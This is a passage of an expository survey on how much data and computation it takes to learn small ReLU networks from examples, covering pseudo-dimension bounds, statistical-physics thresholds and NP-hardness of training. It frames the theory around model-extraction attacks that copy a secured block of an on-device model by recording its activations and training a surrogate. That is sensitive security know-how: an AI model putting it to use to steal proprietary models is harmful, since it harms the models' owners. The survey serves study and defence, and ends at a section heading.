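# Learning small neural networks from examples: how much data and computation it takes

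## The task: copying a small network from its inputs and outputs

Learning a neural network from examples means building a function that imitates an unknown network, using only a list of inputs and the network's output for each. The problem belongs to computational learning theory, which studies how many examples and how much computing time a learning task takes. Researchers in the field prove either that a particular algorithm succeeds or that no fast algorithm can. Proofs of the second kind usually rely on a cryptographic assumption that is widely trusted but unproven. The same problem arises in computer security, when someone tries to copy a commercial model by observing its inputs and outputs, without access to its internals.

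### A model split between open and secure hardware

Companies increasingly run AI models on their customers' machines. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security literature, lists the reasons: privacy rules that keep medical and financial data in-house, faster responses and less network traffic. But the machine's owner can try to steal the model. A common defence is a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose code and data even the operating system can't access. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), it has too little secure memory and computes far too slowly to run a whole language model.

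Designers therefore split the model. Some of the systems that *Amulet* (2025) describes keep only the nonlinear operations inside the secure hardware and send disguised versions of the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor. Others keep a few whole layers from the start, middle or end of the model inside and leave the rest outside. We call the enclosed layers the secured block. The usual assumption, as *MirageNet* (2026) states it, is that the attacker sees everything outside the secure hardware, including activations (the vectors of numbers that one layer passes to the next), but nothing of the hardware's internal state.

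Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested attacks on secured blocks of layers. The attacker knows the block's architecture but not its weights. The attacker sends in prompts, records the vectors that come out of the block, then replaces the block with a randomly initialised module of the same architecture and trains that module. In one version of the attack, the recorded vectors are the training labels. The attacks' success depended heavily on which layers the block contained.

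That version is a regression problem: given pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), find a function h with h(x) close to y. The unknown network that produced the labels is the target network, and the model that the observer fits is the student. A real secured block has thousands of output numbers and operations that mix information between words, but theorists mostly study a far smaller target with a single output number. A proof that the small target is hard to learn also applies to any larger family of networks that contains it, but an algorithm that learns the small target may not work for the larger family.

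### Neurons, layers and depth

A neuron takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The standard choice is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. A network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of k such neurons:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_k ReLU(w_k·x + b_k).

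Each wᵢ is a vector of d weights, bᵢ is a bias, aᵢ is an output weight, and k is the width. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) uses this full form. Many papers drop the biases, and some allow only positive output weights, which prevents one neuron from cancelling another.

In an example with d = 2 and k = 2, the first neuron has w₁ = (1, −1), b₁ = 0 and a₁ = 2, and the second has w₂ = (1, 1), b₂ = −1 and a₂ = −1. At x = (3, 1), the first neuron receives 3 − 1 = 2 and the second receives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so f(x) = 2·2 − 1·3 = 1. At x = (1, 2), the first neuron receives 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0, and the second receives 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so f(x) = 2·0 − 1·2 = −2. An observer sees only the pairs (3, 1) → 1 and (1, 2) → −2, not which neurons were active.

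A network with two hidden layers passes the k hidden values through a second row of neurons before it takes the final weighted sum.

Papers count depth differently, so comparing theorems requires checking each paper's convention. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, count every layer that has weights, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. They also put a ReLU on the output neuron unless they state otherwise. Li and colleagues call a single neuron a network with zero hidden layers, although the formula above with k = 1 would give it one. The 2023 paper describes a 2021 hardness theorem by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi as a result about depth-3 networks, while Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, list it under three hidden layers. Both descriptions are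 correct, because a depth-3 network with a ReLU at the output has three rows of nonlinear units.

### The standard model

Most theorems about this task assume that the inputs are independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate is an independent bell-curve variable with mean 0 and variance 1. They also assume that the labels are either exact, y = f(x), or noisy, y = f(x) + ξ, where ξ is a random error with mean zero, independent of x. The learner receives n pairs (x, y) and outputs a function h. The measure of success is the average squared error E[(h(x) − f(x))²] on fresh inputs from the same distribution. For comparison, a function that ignores its input and always outputs the average label has an error equal to the variance of f.

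Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, set the target accuracy as

E[(h(x) − f(x))²] ≤ ε² (E[f(x)²] + σ²),

where σ² bounds the variance of the noise. With exact labels and ε = 0.1, the student's average squared error may be at most 1% of the average squared label. Other papers require an error below ε outright, so the same symbol can stand for different accuracies.

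The learner has to meet this standard with high probability, not always, because an unlucky sample can mislead any method. This is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Daniely and colleagues require success with probability at least 3/4. The exact figure matters little, because a learner can raise its chance of success by running several times on new data and keeping the student that does best on held-out pairs.

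Exact labels are an idealisation. Li and colleagues argue that practical data always contain some noise, and in a secured block, rounding numbers to limited precision is an obvious source.

### Why Gaussian inputs, and how real activations differ

Some assumption about the inputs seems unavoidable. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have long known the task to be hard, under cryptographic assumptions, when the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, which is partly why research moved to continuous inputs. The Gaussian distribution is the most convenient of these. It is the same in every direction, so only the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them matter, and simple averages over the data reveal a lot about the weights.

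Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, derive the simplest such average. Suppose the target is one neuron, y = ReLU(w·x), and the observer averages the vector y·x over many examples. By Stein's lemma, the average of f(x)·x over Gaussian inputs equals the average gradient of f. The gradient of ReLU(w·x) is w when w·x is positive and zero when it is negative. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is w/2. The observer doubles this average to recover w, and the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to d. With two neurons, the same average is (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)/2, which does not determine w₁ and w₂ separately. Algorithms for wider networks therefore average the product of y and higher-degree polynomials in x.

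Activations inside language models partly resemble a standard Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that the vectors entering a model's feed-forward layers are roughly Gaussian, apart from a few outliers with heavy tails. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a handful of coordinates in every trained transformer examined so far reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, at a single word position and with little change from one input to the next. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured a largest activation of around 8,000 in the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A standard Gaussian spreads its variance equally over all d directions, but in models with such extremes, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance at the affected layers. In other models, it took hundreds of directions to account for that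 much.

An observer can remove part of the mismatch by subtracting the mean and rescaling the data until every direction has variance 1. Adjusting the hidden weights and biases compensates for this linear change, so the target is still a one-hidden-layer network of the same width. But rescaling does not make the data Gaussian, and it magnifies rounding errors in directions where the activations barely vary. Successive words of a text also remain correlated, whereas the theory assumes independent draws. Theorems about Gaussian inputs, whether encouraging or discouraging, are therefore only indirect evidence about a secured block.

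### What counts as a copy

A copier may want the target's behaviour or its actual weights, and it is possible to have the behaviour without the weights. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the four-neuron network

ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(−v·x)

computes the plain linear function (u + v)·x. With u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) the result is x₁ + x₂. With u = (5, 0) and v = (−4, 1) it is x₁ + x₂ again. No amount of data can separate these two sets of weights, yet a student that adds the two coordinates predicts perfectly.

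Parameter recovery is the task of finding the weights themselves. The weights can be found only up to the order and scale of the neurons, because reordering the neurons, or doubling wᵢ and bᵢ while halving aᵢ, leaves the network's output unchanged. Diakonikolas and colleagues noted in 2020 that recovery is impossible without some assumption about the target. The usual assumption is that the hidden weight vectors are linearly independent, which the example above violates because u and −u lie on one line. PAC learning needs no such assumption. Someone stealing a network normally needs only to predict its outputs. The attacker whom Zhou and colleagues describe wants a surrogate that performs about as well as the original, not its exact parameters.

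A proper learner must output a student of the same form as the target, for instance a positive combination of k ReLUs, while an improper learner may output any function that a computer can evaluate quickly. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, give an improper learner whose output is still simple. It uses the identity ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, so a target such as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) equals (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. The algorithm estimates the linear part and the absolute values separately. Small errors in the two estimates do not match, so the student is generally not a positive sum of k ReLUs, but it is a linear function plus at most 2k ReLU terms. Someone who wants a working copy loses very little by this. The distinction matters more for hardness results, because a proof that improper learning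 is hard rules out students of every form, while a proof that proper learning is hard leaves open that a larger or differently built student would work.

### Random examples and chosen inputs

So far the observer has not chosen the inputs. Choosing them makes the task much easier. If the target is ReLU(w·x + b), the observer can find a point where the output is positive, raise the j-th coordinate slightly, and divide the change in output by the size of the step to get exactly wⱼ. Repeating this for each coordinate gives the whole weight vector with d + 1 queries, and the bias follows. This method doesn't work on a random sample, because practically no two inputs differ in only one coordinate.

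The interface determines which description fits a secured block. In the attack described by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker lets the system run as designed and records what crosses the boundary. An attacker may also choose the prompts, but if the block is in the middle of the model, the earlier layers determine which vectors reach it. Feeding arbitrary vectors to the secure hardware would be a different kind of access. Chen and colleagues report that a known algorithm with this access efficiently learns every one-hidden-layer ReLU network.

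### Too little data, or too little time

Copying can fail because the examples do not determine the network, and a faster computer cannot fix this. Suppose the target is a single neuron with 1,000 weights and no bias, and the observer has ten input-output pairs. Any weight vector that has the same dot product as the true one with each of the ten inputs fits the data exactly, and these vectors form a family with 990 free dimensions.

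Copying can also fail because finding the function that fits the examples takes too much computation. A network with 10 neurons and 100 inputs has 10 × (100 + 2) = 1,020 parameters. A billion examples may leave only one function that fits, but a search that tries ten values for each parameter has 10¹⁰²⁰ candidates to check. Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a moderate number of examples is enough in principle to learn one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, and that the open question was computing time. Reducing computing time can also require more examples. Bruna and Hsu observe that, for a wider family of functions that depend on a few hidden directions of the input, the best known fast methods often need more examples than an exhaustive search would.

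"Fast" here means that an algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as k³. For k = 100, that is a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second at a billion steps per second. An exponential algorithm with 2ᵏ steps would take about 40 trillion years. For networks, the size of the problem has several components, and a bound can be polynomial in some but not others. For example, a running time of dᵏ is polynomial in the input dimension d for any fixed width k, but impractical once k is large. Daniely and colleagues call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in d, the number of parameters, the largest permitted weight and 1/ε. When Li and colleagues call a task hard, they mean that no polynomial-time method can do it. These categories are coarse, since an algorithm with a bound of d²⁰ counts as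 efficient but is useless in practice.

Both positive and negative theorems usually concern the worst case. Daniely and colleagues describe it as a game in which an adversary picks the target's weights to make the learner fail, while the inputs remain random. The adversary may, for example, give two neurons almost the same weight vector and opposite output weights, so that they nearly cancel and have little effect on the labels. An algorithm with a worst-case guarantee succeeds against every such choice, which is more than someone copying one particular network needs. A hardness theorem, by contrast, shows only that every fast algorithm fails on some targets, and a network that someone trained for a useful purpose may not be among them.

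Smoothed analysis lies between worst-case and typical-case analysis. An adversary picks the weights, then a small random perturbation shifts all of them before the learner sees any data. The perturbation breaks up arrangements that depend on exact coincidences, such as two weight vectors lying on the same line.

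## How many examples determine the network if computing time is free

Fitting a given data set is NP-hard in general, which means that no polynomial-time method is believed to exist. If computing time is free, however, an observer can try every setting of the student's weights and keep one that reproduces all the recorded outputs. If those outputs are exact, the search always succeeds, because the target's own weights fit every example. Other settings may also fit the examples but predict badly on new inputs, so the observer needs enough examples to rule them out.

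### Equations and unknowns

Examples can determine the weights only up to the order and scale of the neurons. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network has k(d + 2) parameters, but rescaling removes one unknown per neuron, leaving k(d + 1) quantities that affect the outputs. Reordering the neurons does not reduce the number of unknowns, but it gives k! copies of each solution.

Each recorded output number gives one equation in the unknown weights, so a natural guess is that the observer needs as many equations as unknowns. Consider a gated feed-forward block, a common component of language models that processes each word position separately. It multiplies its input by two matrices, passes one result through a nonlinearity, multiplies that by the other result coordinate by coordinate, and uses a third matrix to return to the original dimension. With d = 4,096 and k = 11,008, each matrix has about 45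 million weights, for a total of 135,266,304. Each example gives 4,096 equations, so matching the number of unknowns takes 135,266,304 / 4,096 = 33,024 examples, roughly the number of word positions in a novella. By the same count, a network with as many weights but a single output number would need about 135 million examples.

Symmetries barely change this figure. Doubling one row of the matrix that bypasses the nonlinearity and halving the matching column of the third matrix leaves the block's function unchanged. This kind of rescaling removes one unknown per row, or 11,008 in total, which reduces the number of examples needed by less than three.

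This count is a heuristic, and it can be wrong in either direction. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on every recorded input, no equation contains its weights, however many examples there are. Nonlinear equations can also have several separate solutions, as w² = 4 does. But a single exact output can reveal several weights if they are whole numbers. When the target is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the input is (1, √2), an output of 3 + 5√2 gives both weights. Rounding the outputs prevents this. If the block's weights and outputs are all 16-bit numbers, the outputs of 33,024 examples contain exactly as many bits as the weights, so a much smaller number of examples can't be enough to distinguish all the possible blocks.

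### Pseudo-dimension

Statistical learning theory replaces the number of unknowns with a measure of how many different behaviours a family of networks can show. For networks with one real-valued output, this measure is the pseudo-dimension. Given m inputs and a threshold for each, every network in the family produces one of 2ᵐ possible patterns of outputs above or below the thresholds. The pseudo-dimension is the largest m for which some choice of inputs and thresholds lets the family produce all 2ᵐ patterns. Linear functions of d variables have pseudo-dimension d, the same as their number of weights.

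Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, bounded the largest pseudo-dimension P that ReLU networks with W weights and L layers can have:

c · WL log(W/L) ≤ P ≤ C · WL log W,

where c and C are constants. A network with one hidden layer has L = 2 here, so its pseudo-dimension is at most a constant times W log W. The paper also gives an upper bound with explicit constants. For a network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, which has 1,021 weights if the output neuron has a bias, that bound comes to about 19,500.

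To turn P into a number of examples, suppose first that each label is only yes or no, according to whether the target's output is positive. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of labels on n inputs, but once n exceeds P, the family can produce at most (en/P)ᴾ of them, where e ≈ 2.718. A student that is wrong on a fraction ε of new inputs agrees with all n labels with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn). Multiplying the number of lists by this probability gives a rough bound on the chance that some student this inaccurate fits all the data. The number of lists grows only like a power of n while the probability shrinks exponentially, so the product becomes tiny once n is somewhat larger than (P/ε) log(1/ε). For real-valued outputs in a bounded range, the pseudo-dimension gives similar guarantees, though with noisy labels the number of examples needed grows like about 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

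For the small network with ε = 0.1, P/ε is about 195,000 before constants or logarithms, nearly 200 times the number of weights. The bound is so large partly because it covers every input distribution and every setting of the weights. To prove their lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues built networks that store data in the binary digits of their weights. The first layer selects one weight and the later layers read its digits, so r weights with s digits each can hold rs arbitrary bits. More layers can read more digits, which is why L appears in the bound. A network trained for an ordinary purpose is unlikely to work like this.

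### Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

Other bounds depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. For a one-hidden-layer network without biases, let B be the sum over neurons of |aᵢ| times the length of wᵢ, and suppose that no input is longer than R. A standard argument bounds how well such networks can match n random signs (+1 or −1), since a family that can't match random signs can't overfit much. A sum of neurons with total size B matches the signs no better than B times the best single neuron of size 1, so the bound doesn't depend on the width. The best such neuron has an average correlation with the signs of at most about R/√n. The average absolute error on the sample therefore differs from the error on fresh inputs by at most about BR/√n, and an accuracy of ε takes on the order of (BR/ε)² examples.

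A network with 10,000 neurons and B = 1 thus gets the same guarantee as a single neuron with B = 1. But B often grows with the width. If every wᵢ has length 1 and every aᵢ is ±1/√k, a scaling that keeps typical outputs about the same size as k grows, then B = √k. A Gaussian input has length close to √d, so the bound becomes kd/ε², which is again the number of hidden weights, multiplied by 1/ε² for accuracy. Using weight size instead of the number of weights gives a substantially smaller bound only when a few neurons account for most of B, or when the output weights are much smaller than 1/√k.

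### When the width grows with the input dimension

The bounds so far hold even for the hardest target. Statistical physicists instead calculate the error on a typical target. They draw the target's weights at random, use Gaussian inputs, and let the width k and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio. Their ideal student is given the architecture and the distribution of the weights, but not the weights themselves. It averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, giving more influence to settings that explain the data better. No other method achieves a lower expected squared error from the same examples, even with unlimited computing time. Many of the calculations use the replica method, a technique from physics that lacks a general proof but has often turned out to be exact.

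A number of examples proportional to d is not enough. *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) found that with so few examples, no method predicts better than well-tuned linear regression. The Hermite expansion splits any function of Gaussian inputs into constant, linear, quadratic and higher-degree parts that are uncorrelated with one another. In this case, everything beyond the linear part acts like random noise in the labels. For a wide random ReLU network whose output weights average to zero, the linear part accounts for about 73% of the output's variance, the quadratic part for 23% and the rest for 3%. Linear regression therefore leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained.

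Going further takes on the order of d² examples. The number of weights, kd, also grows as d² when k is proportional to d. Cui and colleagues tested this regime with a ReLU target that had 30 inputs and 20 hidden neurons. A student with 30 hidden neurons, trained with the standard optimiser Adam, reached a squared error of around 10⁻⁵. Kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of functions fixed in advance, learnt only the quadratic approximation of the target, and its error was about a thousand times larger.

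### An exact formula for quadratic neurons

For neurons that square their input, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, derived the lowest possible error exactly. Their target is the average of the k values (wᵢ·x)²/d. It equals xᵀSx/d, where S is the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, so each example is a linear equation in the entries of S. Without noise, the error of the best student reaches zero at

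n/d² = κ − κ²/2 if κ ≤ 1, and n/d² = 1/2 if κ ≥ 1,

where κ = k/d.

Counting unknowns gives the right answer here. The kd weights can vary in k(k − 1)/2 independent directions without changing S, because rotating the neurons among themselves leaves the sum of squares unchanged. With two neurons, for example, replacing w₁ and w₂ by (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 gives the same function, so no number of examples can determine the weights themselves. Subtracting k(k − 1)/2 from kd and dividing by d² gives κ − κ²/2 for large d. Once k exceeds d, S is a general symmetric matrix with d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and dividing by d² gives the 1/2. A target with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons has 500,000 hidden weights, but about 375,000 examples determine its function.

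When k is much smaller than d, the best student's error stays at its no-data value until n reaches half the number of weights. The error is then 4t(1 − t) times that value, where t = n/(kd), and it reaches zero when there is one example per weight.

The result first rested on the replica method and a partly conjectural mathematical argument. A year later, *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) proved it for labels with some added noise, treating the network as one case of recovering a matrix from linear measurements. Computing time is no obstacle for quadratic neurons. Maillard and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that alternates between correcting its estimate of S against the labels and removing noise from the estimate's eigenvalues. It reached the optimal error in every case they examined.

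### The jump to specialisation

A ReLU or tanh neuron also has parts of degree three or more, which break the rotation symmetry, so examples can in principle identify individual neurons. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* that the ideal student passes through two phases as n/d² grows. In the universal phase, it learns the linear part and approximates the quadratic part increasingly well, but none of its neurons lines up with a particular neuron of the target. This phase is called universal because the error does not depend on the distribution of the hidden weights, apart from their mean and variance. In the specialisation phase, the student's neurons align with individual target neurons. The higher-degree parts, which had acted as noise, become predictable and the error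 drops.

For ReLU neurons with k = d/2, equal output weights and label noise of variance 0.1, Barbier and colleagues put the jump at n ≈ 5.54d². At d = 150, this is about 125,000 examples for 11,250 hidden weights, or eleven per weight. The number is so high partly because of the noise. The parts of the network's output of degree three or more, which distinguish the neurons, have a variance of only about 0.011, about a ninth of the noise variance. With tanh, which has no quadratic part, the error stays at the level of the best linear fit until the jump.

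When the target's output weights are unequal, specialisation happens in stages. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), the neurons with the largest output weights align first because they affect the labels most. If the output weights take a continuous range of values, an endless series of small jumps replaces the single jump. A third paper from the group, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with tanh neurons, the same width ratio and noise, and output weights of two magnitudes. The neurons with smaller weights align only at about n = 5d², and by then they make a fairly small difference to the error. The paper also extends the theory to more hidden layers and finds that deeper targets need more data.

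These thresholds are less certain than the formula for quadratic neurons. The later papers revised the theory behind the figure of 5.54, and the group has not shown that its formulas for ReLU are exact. It conjectures that its formulas are exact for one-hidden-layer networks whose nonlinearity has no quadratic part. The predictions agree closely with simulations at dimensions of 150 to 300, including some in which the inputs were images of handwritten digits or the outputs of another network layer.

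### Why the better solution can be hard to find

The simulations also show that an algorithm can fail even with enough data. Barbier and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weight settings and gives higher probability to those that explain the data well. When they started it at the target's own weights, it stayed near them and had the low error of the specialisation phase. When they started it at random weights, it quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stalled there. With output weights drawn from a few fixed values, its escape time grew exponentially with d. Adam stalled in a similar way. An extended version of GAMP-RIE runs in polynomial time, but by design it can only reach the universal solution.

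The error formula suggests why. Let q measure how well the student's neurons overlap with their counterparts in the target, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect alignment. Apart from the quadratic part, which the student can learn without aligning any neurons, q lowers the error only through its third and higher powers, starting with the fourth for ReLU. At q = 0.1, a ReLU student has gained less than a ten-thousandth of the error reduction that full alignment would bring. A random start in high dimension has an overlap close to zero, so small steps towards the target barely lower the error. There are also vastly more weight settings without alignment than with it, and a method that moves in small steps tends to stay among the unaligned ones.

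This evidence concerns particular algorithms and does not prove that every fast algorithm fails. It also depends on the target. When the output weights came from a continuous Gaussian distribution, which is arguably closer to a trained network than a few fixed values, Barbier and colleagues found no clear sign of exponential growth and called their tests inconclusive. Cui and colleagues trained a student with Adam that learned such a target almost perfectly, but the target had only 30 inputs and no label noise. At that size, even an exponential training time can be feasible.

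## Why fitting a given data set is NP-hard, and what that leaves open

Barbier's simulations tested a few algorithms on random targets. Complexity theorists study a broader problem, called the training problem, which is to find the weights that minimise a given architecture's total squared error on a finite list of input-output pairs. The pairs can come from any source. The data are realisable if some weights give zero error, as is always the case when a target network produced the labels exactly.

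A problem belongs to NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, including many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which decades of work have produced none. The usual proof that fitting a data set is NP-hard is a reduction, which translates each instance of a known NP-hard problem into a data set, so that a fast way to fit the data would also be a fast way to solve the original problem.

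### Two hidden threshold neurons

The classic result comes from Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), which studies a network with n inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. All three neurons are threshold units, which output +1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. Deciding whether any weights reproduce the labels in a given list of examples is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP), even when the number of examples grows only in proportion to n.

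Blum and Rivest's reduction starts from set splitting. Given some elements and a collection of subsets, the task is to divide the elements into two groups so that no subset falls entirely within one group. They turn each element into a negative example with a single one at its position, and each subset into a positive example with ones at its members. The origin is also a positive example. With three elements and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the positive examples are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

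Each hidden neuron divides the space with a plane. Suppose the output neuron is positive only when both hidden neurons are. Then neither plane may separate a positive point from the origin, and every negative point must be cut off by at least one plane. If a plane cut off both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), it would also cut off their sum (1, 1, 0), which is positive. Neither plane can therefore cut off every element of a subset, so the two planes give a valid split. In the example, the planes −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −1/2 and 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −1/2 fit all six points and give the groups {1, 3} and {2}. Six further points in three extra dimensions rule out other behaviour by the output neuron.

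### ReLU neurons

Papers sometimes cite this theorem for ReLU networks, but Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) could not see how to derive the ReLU case from it and proved that case separately in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*. For one ReLU neuron without a bias, linear programming fits realisable data in polynomial time, because each positive label y gives an equation w·x = y and each zero label gives an inequality w·x ≤ 0. If no neuron fits the data exactly, finding the best one is NP-hard. With two or more neurons, fitting is NP-hard even for realisable data.

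In that theorem the width can stay at two while the input dimension grows. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that the problem is also NP-hard with two-dimensional inputs if the width can grow. Their building block is a "levee", a function that is zero outside a straight stripe of the plane, rises to 1 at the stripe's edges and stays flat in between. With t = x₂ − s·x₁, four neurons produce it:

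ReLU(t + 2) − ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2).

The slope s sets the stripe's direction. Froese and Hertrich place data points so that four neurons can fit them only with a levee that runs in one of a few directions. Fitting the points then means choosing one of these directions, and many such choices together encode a logic puzzle.

If the width k and the input dimension d are both fixed, a network can be fitted in polynomial time. The best exact algorithm that Froese and Hertrich cite tries every way each neuron's hyperplane can divide the n examples into active and inactive ones. For each choice of divisions and output-weight signs, finding the best weights is a convex problem, which standard methods solve quickly. The algorithm takes about 2ᵏ·n^(dk) steps, multiplied by a polynomial factor. For 10 neurons, 100 input dimensions and 1,000 examples, this is about 10³⁰⁰³ steps.

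### Several outputs and finite precision

A secured block has thousands of outputs, and a second output already appears to make exact fitting harder. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that training a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables with whole-number coefficients has a real root. Problems of this difficulty are called ∃ℝ-complete, and most researchers believe they are harder than anything in NP. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) had already proved ∃ℝ-completeness for networks with specially chosen connections. The later proof covers ordinary networks, which connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer.

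The proof represents real variables by the slopes of the network's function in different stripes. A data point where stripes overlap forces their contributions to add up to a given value, which encodes equations such as X + Y = Z. Because the two outputs share the same hidden neurons, the data can also enforce X·Y = 1. Together, these two kinds of equation can express any polynomial equation. As a result, some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

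Computers don't store irrational weights, so a copier never faces data sets that require them. If the target's weights are 16-bit numbers, then some set of 16-bit weights fits the data. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) analyses training when the weights must be fractions with a limited number of digits. For ReLU networks of any depth, this limit removes the extra difficulty of ∃ℝ, because a computer can check proposed weights quickly. The problem is still NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete. For deep networks whose neurons apply a polynomial such as t², the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so the length of the intermediate values can double at every layer, while a ReLU layer adds only a modest number of digits. However, the #P-hardness proof uses an artificial error measure that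 depends on one chosen digit of the output, and real hardware rounds long numbers.

### From hard training to hard copying

These proofs would rule out copying a network from examples only if the copier had to fit the data sets used in the proofs, had to use a student network of exactly the same form as the target, and needed the smallest possible error.

The hardness proofs use adversarial data sets. Blum and Rivest choose every point, as do Froese and Hertrich, whereas a copier's inputs come from some distribution, and there is no reason to expect them to encode a logic puzzle. For a single ReLU neuron with noisy labels, finding the best fit to arbitrary data is NP-hard, but with Gaussian inputs and independent noise, the average of y·x recovers the weights, as explained earlier. Goel and colleagues note that a learner that worked for every input distribution and always returned a network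 of the target's form could also solve the training problem. NP-hardness therefore rules out a universal learner of that kind, but not one that works only for Gaussian inputs. Bertschinger and colleagues know of no direct consequence of the ∃ℝ result for learning.

Someone who wants to reproduce a network's outputs can also train a different kind of model. Blum and Rivest gave an early example, a network whose output neuron is positive exactly when its two hidden neurons disagree. Training this network is again NP-complete, at least when inputs may take three values. But the hidden neurons disagree exactly when the product of their two linear functions is negative, and this product is a quadratic function of the inputs. A single threshold unit that receives the inputs and all their pairwise products can therefore fit the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

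Goel and colleagues cite a more general theorem: nobody can base the hardness of improper learning, where the student may take any form, on P ≠ NP alone, unless much of what complexity theorists believe is false. Hardness results that cover students of every form therefore rest on cryptographic or similar assumptions.

Tolerating some error helps less. The theorems for two or more ReLU neurons hold even when a perfect fit exists. The minimum error is then zero, and so is any multiple of it, so no fast algorithm can guarantee an error within a fixed multiple of the minimum. A copier would accept a small fixed error ε, and for this goal Goel and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the dimension and the number of examples. But it requires data and weights of bounded size, and for realisable data its running time is exponential in about k³/ε. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1,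 that exponent is 10,000 before constants and logarithms. For Gaussian inputs, the exponent also grows with d. These inputs have length about √d, so scaling them to length 1 divides the squared outputs, and therefore the permitted error, by d. On arbitrary data, if the student must keep the target's form, a dependence on 1/ε in the exponent is unavoidable under a standard strengthening of P ≠ NP.

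### Students wider than the target

The simplest change to the student is to make it wider. In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014), Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir observed that a student with at least as many hidden neurons as examples is easy to fit. The learner draws the hidden weights at random, keeps them fixed, and solves for the output weights. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 hidden neurons, each example gives one linear equation in the 1,000 output weights, and this system almost always has an exact solution.

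Such a student would fit random labels just as well, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict new outputs. The useful range is in between. Livni and colleagues generated data from a random ReLU network with 150 inputs and 60 hidden neurons. They then trained students with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden neurons by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. The wider students converged much faster.

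Widening can also help in deeper networks. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, replace each hidden neuron that feeds several later neurons with copies that each feed one. The wider network can compute everything the original could, but the copies may take different weights. For any fixed architecture, this widened version can be trained to the smallest possible error in time polynomial in the number of examples. Whether the same holds for the original architecture is an open problem. The algorithm is impractical because the exponent of its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

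### Where gradient descent gets stuck

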